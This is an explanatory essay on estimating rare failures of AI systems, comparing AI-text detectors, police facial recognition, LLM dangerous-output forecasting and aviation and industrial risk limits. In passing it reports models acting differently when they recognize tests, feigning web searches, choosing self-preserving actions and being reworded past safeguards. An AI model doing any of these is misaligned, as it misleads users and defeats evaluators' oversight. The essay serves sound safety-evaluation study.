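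The calculation assumes that people wrote nearly all of the papers, which is reasonable for 2022 because ChatGPT came out only in late November. The 750 are papers, not students. A student who submits 40 papers during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag if errors were random. But Vanderbilt also noted that detectors are more likely to flag work by non-native English speakers, so those students could face repeated accusations while most of their classmates face none.

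Vanderbilt had other reasons besides the count. Turnitin had given less than 24 hours' notice and initially no way to disable the feature. Turnitin said the detector looked for patterns common in AI writing but did not explain what they were. Vanderbilt also doubted that anyone could reliably detect AI text at all, and it had concerns about giving student work to other detection companies. Baylor University in Texas let its access lapse at the end of 2023, also largely because of doubts about accuracy, according to its *Turnitin AI Expiration* (2023).

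The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* reports that Turnitin preferred to miss some AI text rather than falsely accuse someone, and that it advised teachers to take its detector's predictions with "a big grain of salt".

How far a teacher should trust a flag depends on how many students use AI. Suppose that AI wrote 10% of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers, and that the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 6,000 papers and wrongly flag 675, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. If AI wrote half of the papers, there would be 375 false flags, and almost 99% of flags would be correct. In 2022, when AI wrote almost none of the papers, nearly every flag would have been wrong. Vanderbilt's figure of 750 is therefore a fair estimate of how many innocent students' papers are at risk, but it doesn't show that a teacher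 should disbelieve most flags today.

Detectors have also improved since Vanderbilt's decision. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had false alarm and miss rates close to zero, even for short passages and for text that other software had disguised. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text. Vanderbilt therefore seems to have been too pessimistic in doubting that detection is possible, but the result is not evidence about Turnitin's product. Austin Peay State University, also in Tennessee, still warns in its *Generative AI Resources* that accuracy varies significantly between detectors.

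### What happens after a false alarm

Someone the Met's cameras misidentify can usually clear up the mistake by showing a passport, but the experience can still be frightening. In February 2024 officers outside London Bridge station held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to protect young people from knife crime, for 30 minutes until he showed them a photo of his passport. Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology, but a court found it lawful. Garbett complains that Londoners have no right to a record of such a stop because the police don't have to make one.

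A student falsely accused of using AI has no document like a passport to settle the question. When a teacher suspects plagiarism, they can compare the paper with the text it copied. Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* points out that the AI detector offers no such comparison. Drafts and earlier essays may help, but they don't prove who wrote the final version. The accusation can last for weeks, and the teacher who made it may also be the one who judges it.

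These differences help explain why the Met is expanding its system while Vanderbilt stopped using the detector. The false alarm rates differ even more. If the Met's cameras had wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, they would have produced about 35,000 false alerts in 2025, more than 16 for every correct alert. A detector with the Met's actual false alarm rate would wrongly flag about one Vanderbilt paper every four years.

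The benefits are harder to compare. The Met made roughly 90 arrests for each false alert in 2025, but police might have caught some of those people without the cameras, and theft was the most common offense in its annual report. Garbett argues that the force has never properly compared the technology's costs and results with those of other methods. The accuracy figures also leave out any loss of privacy for people the cameras scanned correctly. For Vanderbilt, the benefit was the number of cheating cases the detector helped teachers prove, which would be very few if they had no evidence beyond a flag.

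Austin Peay kept Turnitin's detector but tells teachers to use it only as one part of a review that includes a direct conversation with the student. This policy doesn't change the number of false alarms, but it can make each one less harmful if the teacher is willing to believe the student. Human checks are not always reliable. In the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, London's officers had two photographs to compare before they stopped anyone, and they were still wrong in 14 of 22 cases.

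## Rare dangerous outputs: what small tests miss in billions of queries

The Metropolitan Police can apologize to ten misidentified people a year and keep using its cameras. Some AI failures would be too serious to handle that way. If a chatbot gave a terrorist the missing step in making a weapon that could kill thousands of people, its good answers to everyone else would not make up for it. For any harm this large, people need to know how likely it is to happen even once.

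### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that every use of a system has the same small chance p of a dangerous failure, and that the uses are independent. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, and N uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^N. What remains is the chance of at least one failure:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a failure rate of one in a million and a million uses, this gives

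1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%

The expected number of failures is 1, but a failure is not certain. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers for a model that gets a million queries a day, and treats the chance of at least one failure as roughly equal to the expected number. But 37% of such days would have no failures, 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. The chance and the expected number are close only when both are small, as in the first two rows of the table.

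| Uses | Expected failures at 1 in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

If an AI system produces a dangerous output once in a million uses, a company that tests it 1,000 times will almost certainly miss the problem, but users will encounter it about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

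An assistant that answers a billion questions a day would need a failure rate of about 1 in 36 trillion questions to keep the chance of a single failure below 1% a year. But most questions give the assistant no opportunity to fail in this way. If one question in a million asks for something dangerous, the assistant receives 365,000 such requests a year, and it could meet the same target with a failure rate of about 1 in 36 million on those requests.

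The rate of dangerous outputs is unlikely to be zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that newly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and later safety training and guardrails only make them improbable.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

Say a company puts 1,000 dangerous requests to its model and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. As with robotaxi deaths, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

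(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So 1,000 × p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 0.3%. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact version, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.299% for 1,000 tests.

Over a billion uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3 million failures. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true number may be far lower or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, reports that regulatory guidance applies the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and that the resulting frequencies can be higher than the real ones. The review adds that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 requests were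 in Swahili, the limit for Swahili would be about 6%.

To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses would cause less than one failure on average, a company would need 3 billion independent tests without a failure. Broadwater warns that estimates can be too optimistic when a model's outputs are correlated. If a model nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, running 100 prompts ten times each gives little more information than 100 tests. If none of those runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3% than 0.3%.

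OpenAI has enlarged its tests by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often known kinds of misbehavior would occur were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates after release. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a fault where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

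After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real replies and found no new type of misbehavior. They calculated that the audit could rule out only types that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%, but they assumed that an audit might miss any type with fewer than ten examples. A type that the audit missed could therefore occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

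Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. Such a simulation has about a 10% chance of containing one. A billion conversations would contain about 100.

### Forecasting from hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

Testers lose information when they record only whether each answer was safe. A model may refuse two dangerous queries in a test even though it would comply with one of them once in 50 tries and with the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference in probability to predict failures that have not happened yet.

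In one method, evaluators start with a few hundred queries of the kind they are worried about. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the dangerous behavior. The most direct way is to ask the same query many times and count how often the behavior appears. They then concentrate on the queries with the highest probabilities, because much of the risk usually comes from those few.

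The more queries there are, the higher the highest probability that any one of them produces a dangerous output will be, much as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Jones and colleagues found that if this highest probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent moves toward zero by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the following invented example, it moves a third of the way each time.

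| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see no dangerous answers. But 100,000 queries after release would probably include one that gets a dangerous answer about once in 60 tries.

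In practice, the researchers fit a straight line. They convert each of the ten highest probabilities into a score, −log(−log p), and compare it with the query's rank:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries with at least that score, and a and b come from the fit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers events like record floods, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to fall nearly on a straight line. The researchers extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release and read off the highest probability.

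They can also use the forecast probabilities to calculate the chance that at least one of n queries gets a dangerous answer:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. The result can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

Most of the experiments involved requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time. Across all settings, including forecasts from only 100 queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts outside that range must therefore typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was under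 2 percentage points.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a company that should be worried.

The method also predicted fairly well whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Its average error for the worst case was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

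To save computing time, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword in most of the misuse experiments. A model can convey the same information in many other words, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller test with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The forecasts rest on just ten queries, so a different test set could give noticeably different forecasts.

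The biggest uncertainty is how far the line continues. The experiments extended it by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is deep down from temperatures measured at shallow depths. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which shallow measurements would miss. The line for AI failures could also bend somewhere between 90,000 queries and a billion.

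Developers can also look for failures directly through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This can reveal a flaw that needs fixing, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not provide an estimate of its probability. Jones and colleagues add that red-teaming can turn up failures too rare to ever occur in practice and miss others because testers looked in the wrong place.

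### The same query 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured harmful answers directly, rather than a fixed sentence. They put 313 harmful queries to five small models that anyone can download, without tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Each model first answered every query once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each query. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful.

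| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one try | Queries with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of queries that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, not the share of answers that were harmful. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore come from as few as 232 harmful answers among 3.13 million, or 0.007%.

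More sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query the order reversed.

Sampling every query 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

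Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original model is

(100 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 2,000) = 1 in 10,000

With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would see no failures 95% of the time. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

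The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Its results also depend on the AI judge's accuracy. When harmful answers are very rare, even a good judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures, as they can with facial recognition.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare outputs using only a model's answers. They split a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply, for example, they find the prompts that lead to the longest tenth of replies, try variations of those prompts, and repeat. If three steps each have a probability of 10%, the final event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated the probability of excessively long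 output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such output wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone. Software assembled the prompts from word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as rates in real use.

### Consistency on easy questions

A failure rate that looks small for a single answer can be large for a series of answers, even on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly.

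The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some weaker models did far worse, and one scored 18.6%. The top five all scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could solve the problems but did not do so every time.

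Under the stricter rule, the researchers scored groups of answers instead of single answers, so the drop from about 97% to 86% does not mean that the models made more mistakes. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text would probably see fewer failures. A model that succeeds on one try in four is good enough for a user who wants to count mugs, but a safeguard against dangerous requests, which the exam did not test, has to work on every try.

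### What the formulas leave out

The basic formula gives every use the same chance of failure, but a few users may account for most of the risk, because someone who gets a refusal can ask again. If a dangerous request succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, a person whose software sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, compared with 0.1% for a person who tries once.

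A company can reduce this risk without improving the model. If it suspended accounts after 20 dangerous requests, the same person's chance would fall from 63% to 2%, but using 50 accounts would bring it back to 63%. Persistent users also learn from each refusal, and rewording a request can matter more than repeating it. When Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword their queries without trying to defeat the safeguards, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

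Jones and colleagues assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test, and did not study people who adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from queries they had held back, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both the test and the forecast.

Even OpenAI's main study, which replayed past conversations, excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and queries that other companies' software sends directly to the model. Excluding software queries matters because software is the easiest way to repeat a request thousands of times. People may also use a more capable model for tasks that never appeared in the older conversations.

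A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real users. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, thousands of safe test answers could be weak evidence of how it treats real users.

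All of these methods count outputs, and an output can look dangerous without helping anyone do harm. Jones and colleagues looked for a sentence or keyword, and Angell and colleagues relied on a judge's reading of the text. Neither group checked whether the instructions would work, whether the reader has the skill and materials to follow them, or whether a library book contains the same information.

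Suppose a model gives 1,000 people dangerous instructions in a year. If 1 in 100,000 people is willing and able to carry out an attack because of the instructions, the chance of at least one attack is 1%. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 63%. More samples from the model can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because the rate depends on the people who use the model.

Counts of dangerous outputs can also be too low. Someone could piece together a dangerous plan from a dozen answers that each look harmless, and a judge that reads one answer at a time would record no failures.

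## How much risk is acceptable: limits from aviation and industrial safety

Tests and forecasts can estimate how often an AI system will fail dangerously, but people still have to decide what rate is acceptable. Aviation regulators have used a numerical limit since the 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects aircraft makers to show that any failure that would kill several people has a probability of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight. Industrial safety regulators instead limit the risk to one person over a year or a lifetime.

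### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

The number goes back to the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of these, so they wanted such faults to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

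To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to analyze every hazard on the aircraft and add up the probabilities, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

1 per 1,000,000 hours × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 per 1,000,000,000 hours

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a higher figure, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, but regulators chose one per 10 million because they wanted safety to improve. In both accounts, regulators started with a total rate they would tolerate and worked backwards to a rate for a single failure. Because this total was a rate per hour, it did not limit the number of accidents per year.

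Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|
| Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |
| Serious injury or death of a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |

The FAA also defines the top category in words, as a failure that nobody expects to happen in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. This definition limits the number of failures, and it can conflict with the limit on the rate. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 6% chance of ever happening. With 10,000 aircraft, the chance is 45%, so a popular aircraft needs a lower rate to satisfy the same definition.

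No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours. The world's large commercial jets flew a combined 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Engineers rely on backups instead, because the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But a fire or a design mistake can disable both at once, so the FAA also expects manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts evidence of a rigorous development process.

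### Accidents as air traffic grew

The one-in-a-billion figure has not changed since the 1970s, and the FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals. If the actual accident rate had also stayed the same, growing traffic would have brought more crashes. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) warned of this because the US fatal accident rate had been low but flat for two decades. It cited Boeing's projection that, at an unchanged global rate, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the industry feared that the number of accidents would alarm the public even if flying became no more dangerous for each passenger.

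The commission responded to this forecast of a count by setting a target for the rate, which was to cut fatal accidents per flight by 80% within ten years. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that the US rate fell by about 65%, short of the target.

Boeing reports that worldwide departures rose 22% from the previous decade to the latest one while the fatal accident rate fell 60%, so the number of fatal accidents fell by about half. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted four fatal jet accidents in 2025. At the rate per flight hour that British regulators assumed for Concorde, jets would have had about 78 severe accidents that year.

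The fixed limit for individual failures cannot account for all of the improvement in aviation safety, since it covers only aircraft systems and most accidents have other causes. The limit remained the standard for approving designs, while the expected number of crashes became a reason to demand more from the whole industry.

### Britain's limits on individual risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, sets limits on the risk to an individual. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* uses these limits to sort risks into three regions. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally unacceptable for members of the public, whatever the benefits. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. A risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually asks for further precautions only if they are reasonably practicable.

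Between these limits, people may have to tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, but whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a company's chemical plant gives each of 1,000 neighbors a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year, and a new valve would halve that risk. The valve would prevent one death every 200 years on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £10,000 a year. HSE deliberately weights the comparison toward safety, so the company might have to install the valve even if it cost £20,000 a year.

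HSE's limits on individual risk don't depend on how many people face the risk. In the late 1990s, the average person in Britain had a 1 in 1.51 million chance each year of dying from gas fires, explosions or carbon monoxide poisoning, which is in HSE's broadly acceptable region. In a population of about 57 million, that was about 38 deaths a year. HSE notes that gas incidents continued to cause public concern, especially when landlords had skipped simple safety checks.

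The same limits would allow far more deaths from a popular AI system. If an assistant had 1 billion users and each faced a 1 in a million risk of death a year, 1,000 of them would die each year. At 1 in 10,000, 100,000 would die. A government would find it hard to call even 1,000 deaths a year broadly acceptable.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from an industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. The total number of such accidents again depends on exposure, here the number of sites. Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites in the 2000s. If all of them had been exactly at the limit, the country could have expected such an accident every three and a half years. HSE estimated that about 50 sites exceeded the limit.

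### The US benzene rule

In its rule on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered both individual risk and the number of people exposed. The EPA (1989) aimed to limit the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk to about 1 in 10,000, and to keep the risk at or below 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

The two parts protect different people. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that about half of all Americans breathed some benzene from industrial sources, and that for most people the cancer risk from benzene was about one in a million. If 120 million people each had that risk, about 120 would eventually get cancer from benzene. If 1,000 people lived beside the worst plants and each had a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cases among them would be 0.1. A limit on the highest individual risk would not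 prevent the 120 cases, and a regulator who considered only the total number of cases could overlook the 1,000 people beside the plants.

The EPA's ceiling for the most exposed person is a 1 in 10,000 risk over a lifetime, whereas HSE sets its limits per year. Spread over 70 years, the EPA's ceiling is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which is close to what HSE considers broadly acceptable.

### Adler and Frick on expected deaths and individual risk

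Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about which kind of risk should matter. Adler (2005), in *Against 'Individual Risk'*, argues that regulators should choose policies by population risk, or by another measure that accounts for how many people are exposed. Adler objects that US agencies, including those responsible for food, workplaces and nuclear power, often use individual risk instead.

Suppose one hazard gives 100 people a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each year, and another gives 100 million people a 1 in 5 million chance. The first kills one person every 50 years and the second kills 20 people a year. A regulator who acts only when someone's risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 would tackle the first hazard and ignore the second. Adler's approach would usually give the second priority.

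The best reply is that total expected deaths don't show who bears the risk. Judged only by that total, giving ten people a 50% chance of dying is better than giving 60 million people a 1 in 10 million chance each, because the first kills five people on average and the second kills six. The ten could reasonably object that nobody should have to face such a high risk so that everyone else can avoid a tiny one. HSE's upper limit protects people in their position.

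Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, described a similar objection to adding up harms. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains that under what Starr called an individual value system, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Adler can accommodate part of this objection. His later book, *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, also considers prioritarianism, the view that benefits to worse-off people should count for more.

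In *Contractualism and social risk*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2015) defends the use of individual risk as a measure. He starts from contractualism, a theory on which an action is acceptable only if the person acting can justify it to each individual it affects. Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's and do not add complaints together. In Frick's version, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their chances before anyone knows who will suffer.

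Suppose 100 million people use a health assistant that helps each of them but also gives each a 1 in 10 million chance of dying because of an error. About ten users will die, and the chance that nobody does is only 1 in 22,000. But each user has good reason to accept the assistant in advance, since its benefit to them outweighs such a small risk. On Frick's view, its maker can therefore justify it to every user, including those who will die.

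Critics reply that this makes too much depend on ignorance. If a blood test could have identified the ten beforehand, each would have had an overwhelming complaint, yet the same ten people die with or without the test. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, raises this problem but points out that judging only by outcomes might require society to ban ordinary driving, if one victim's death always outweighed small benefits to other people. Suikkanen proposes weighing both the harm people end up suffering and the risk they had to live with.

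In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) examines a related conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and finds that Frick's kind of theory matches common moral judgments in many such cases but perhaps not all.

Frick's argument is strongest for AI when users themselves benefit and face roughly equal risks. It is weaker for pedestrians who are near robotaxis but never ride in them. It also does little to excuse a company that can tell which users are in danger. Suppose an assistant with 1 billion users causes 100 deaths a year, an average risk of 1 in 10 million. If all 100 deaths occur among the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal intent, those users face a risk of 1 in 15,000, and the company has software that can identify many of them. *RADE* (2026), a proposed method for judging whether an AI system is safe enough to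 deploy, warns that a system can meet every limit on average while one group has a much higher failure rate.

Adler's measure is more useful for deciding where to spend money on safety, because it counts every death that the money could prevent. A separate cap on individual risk would protect small groups that might be left at high risk if spending were based only on the total number of deaths prevented.

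### Calculating a permitted rate of serious AI errors

The Concorde regulators' method of dividing a tolerated total also works for AI. Suppose a government decides that a type of AI system may cause at most 100 serious injuries or deaths a year. People use the system a trillion times a year, and 1% of its serious errors injure or kill someone. Then

permitted rate of serious errors = tolerated harms ÷ (uses × share of serious errors that cause harm)

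100 ÷ (1,000,000,000,000 × 0.01) = 1 in 100 million uses

The residual rate of serious errors would have to be at or below this figure. Trivial errors could be far more common, as the FAA allows minor failures to occur a million times as often as catastrophic ones.

The next table shows what happens as people use the system more. The middle column keeps the number of harms at 100, and the last column keeps the error rate at 1 in 100 million.

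| Uses a year | Permitted error rate with a limit of 100 harms | Harms with a limit of 1 error in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 100 |
| 10 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 |

If the limit is a fixed number of errors, a company whose product is used ten times as much has to make it ten times as safe per use, whereas a fixed error rate lets the company stop improving the product while harm grows tenfold. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by half between October 2025 and November 2026. If each user asked as much as before, its rate of serious errors would have had to fall by a third to keep the number of errors the same.

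A fixed count penalizes popular products, and it also requires deciding whether the limit applies to each company or to the whole industry. If each company may cause 100 harms, ten companies may cause 1,000, and a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. If the whole industry shares a limit of 100, somebody has to divide it up, and there may be nothing left for a new company. A practical compromise would be to set a maximum rate for each product and lower it when total harm across the industry approaches a limit.

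The total also has to cover every kind of serious error. If regulators expected 20 kinds and gave each an equal share of the 100 harms, the permitted rate for each would drop to 1 in 2 billion uses.

Proving such rates would be difficult. By the rule of three, a company would need 300 million independent tests without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 100 million. Like an aircraft maker, it could combine safeguards instead. If a model answers 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests and a filter misses 1 in 10,000 of those answers, 1 dangerous request in 100 million gets through. This holds only if the two fail independently, but a wording that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

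The 1% figure is even harder to establish than the error rate, because it depends on what users do with a wrong answer. The FAA considers it not feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by flight crews, who have far more training and supervision than people asking a chatbot about chest pain. If the true share were 10%, the permitted error rate would be a tenth as high.

### Proposals for numeric limits on AI

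Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would set numerical limits on AI risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that regulators eventually define how much risk is acceptable to society as a combination of probability and severity. Its example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure seems meant to illustrate the format, because 10% is a very loose limit. If ten models each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such attack would be 65% a year.

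*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes failure budgets, which limit failures per 1,000 requests and give severe failures extra weight. For high-risk uses, it suggests a limit of 0.1% on undetected failures. A company could check whether it was meeting that limit with a few thousand well-chosen tests. But at a billion requests a day, the limit would still allow a million undetected failures daily. The paper treats setting the budget as a business and legal decision that a company should make before it picks a model, which at least prevents the company from fitting the limit to a model it already wants to use.

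In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests a far lower limit for human extinction. He reasons that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. This limit depends heavily on the meltdown figure he starts from. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which proposes that the board of a central AI project set limits on risk, cites a US requirement that reactor designs have less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. That requirement allows a risk 1,000 times as high as Russell's figure for a meltdown.

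Expected deaths alone are a poor guide at this extreme. A one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing 8 billion people gives only eight expected deaths a year, but that figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If the loss is treated as infinite, even a negligible probability outweighs any benefit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that the ALARP principle eases this problem because it lets a developer stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. This is only a partial solution, because no precaution is disproportionate to an infinite loss. An upper limit on the probability, like HSE's limit for accidents with many deaths, can be set without putting a value on the loss.

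AI companies mostly use other kinds of limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, without stating how likely harm is. Many also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline that each company chooses for itself. If every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest ones, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

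*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows that companies are far from the aviation model. For example, it scored OpenAI's framework 10% on stating risk tolerances as scenarios with probabilities. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm would be too high.

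A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability of disaster. A regulator could set the acceptable risk first and use it to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a margin of safety to allow for errors in risk estimates. The margin might have to be large, because Jones, Tong and their colleagues' forecasts of rare dangerous outputs were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A company with a similar forecasting method and a limit of 1 in 100 million might have to aim for 1 in 5 billion.

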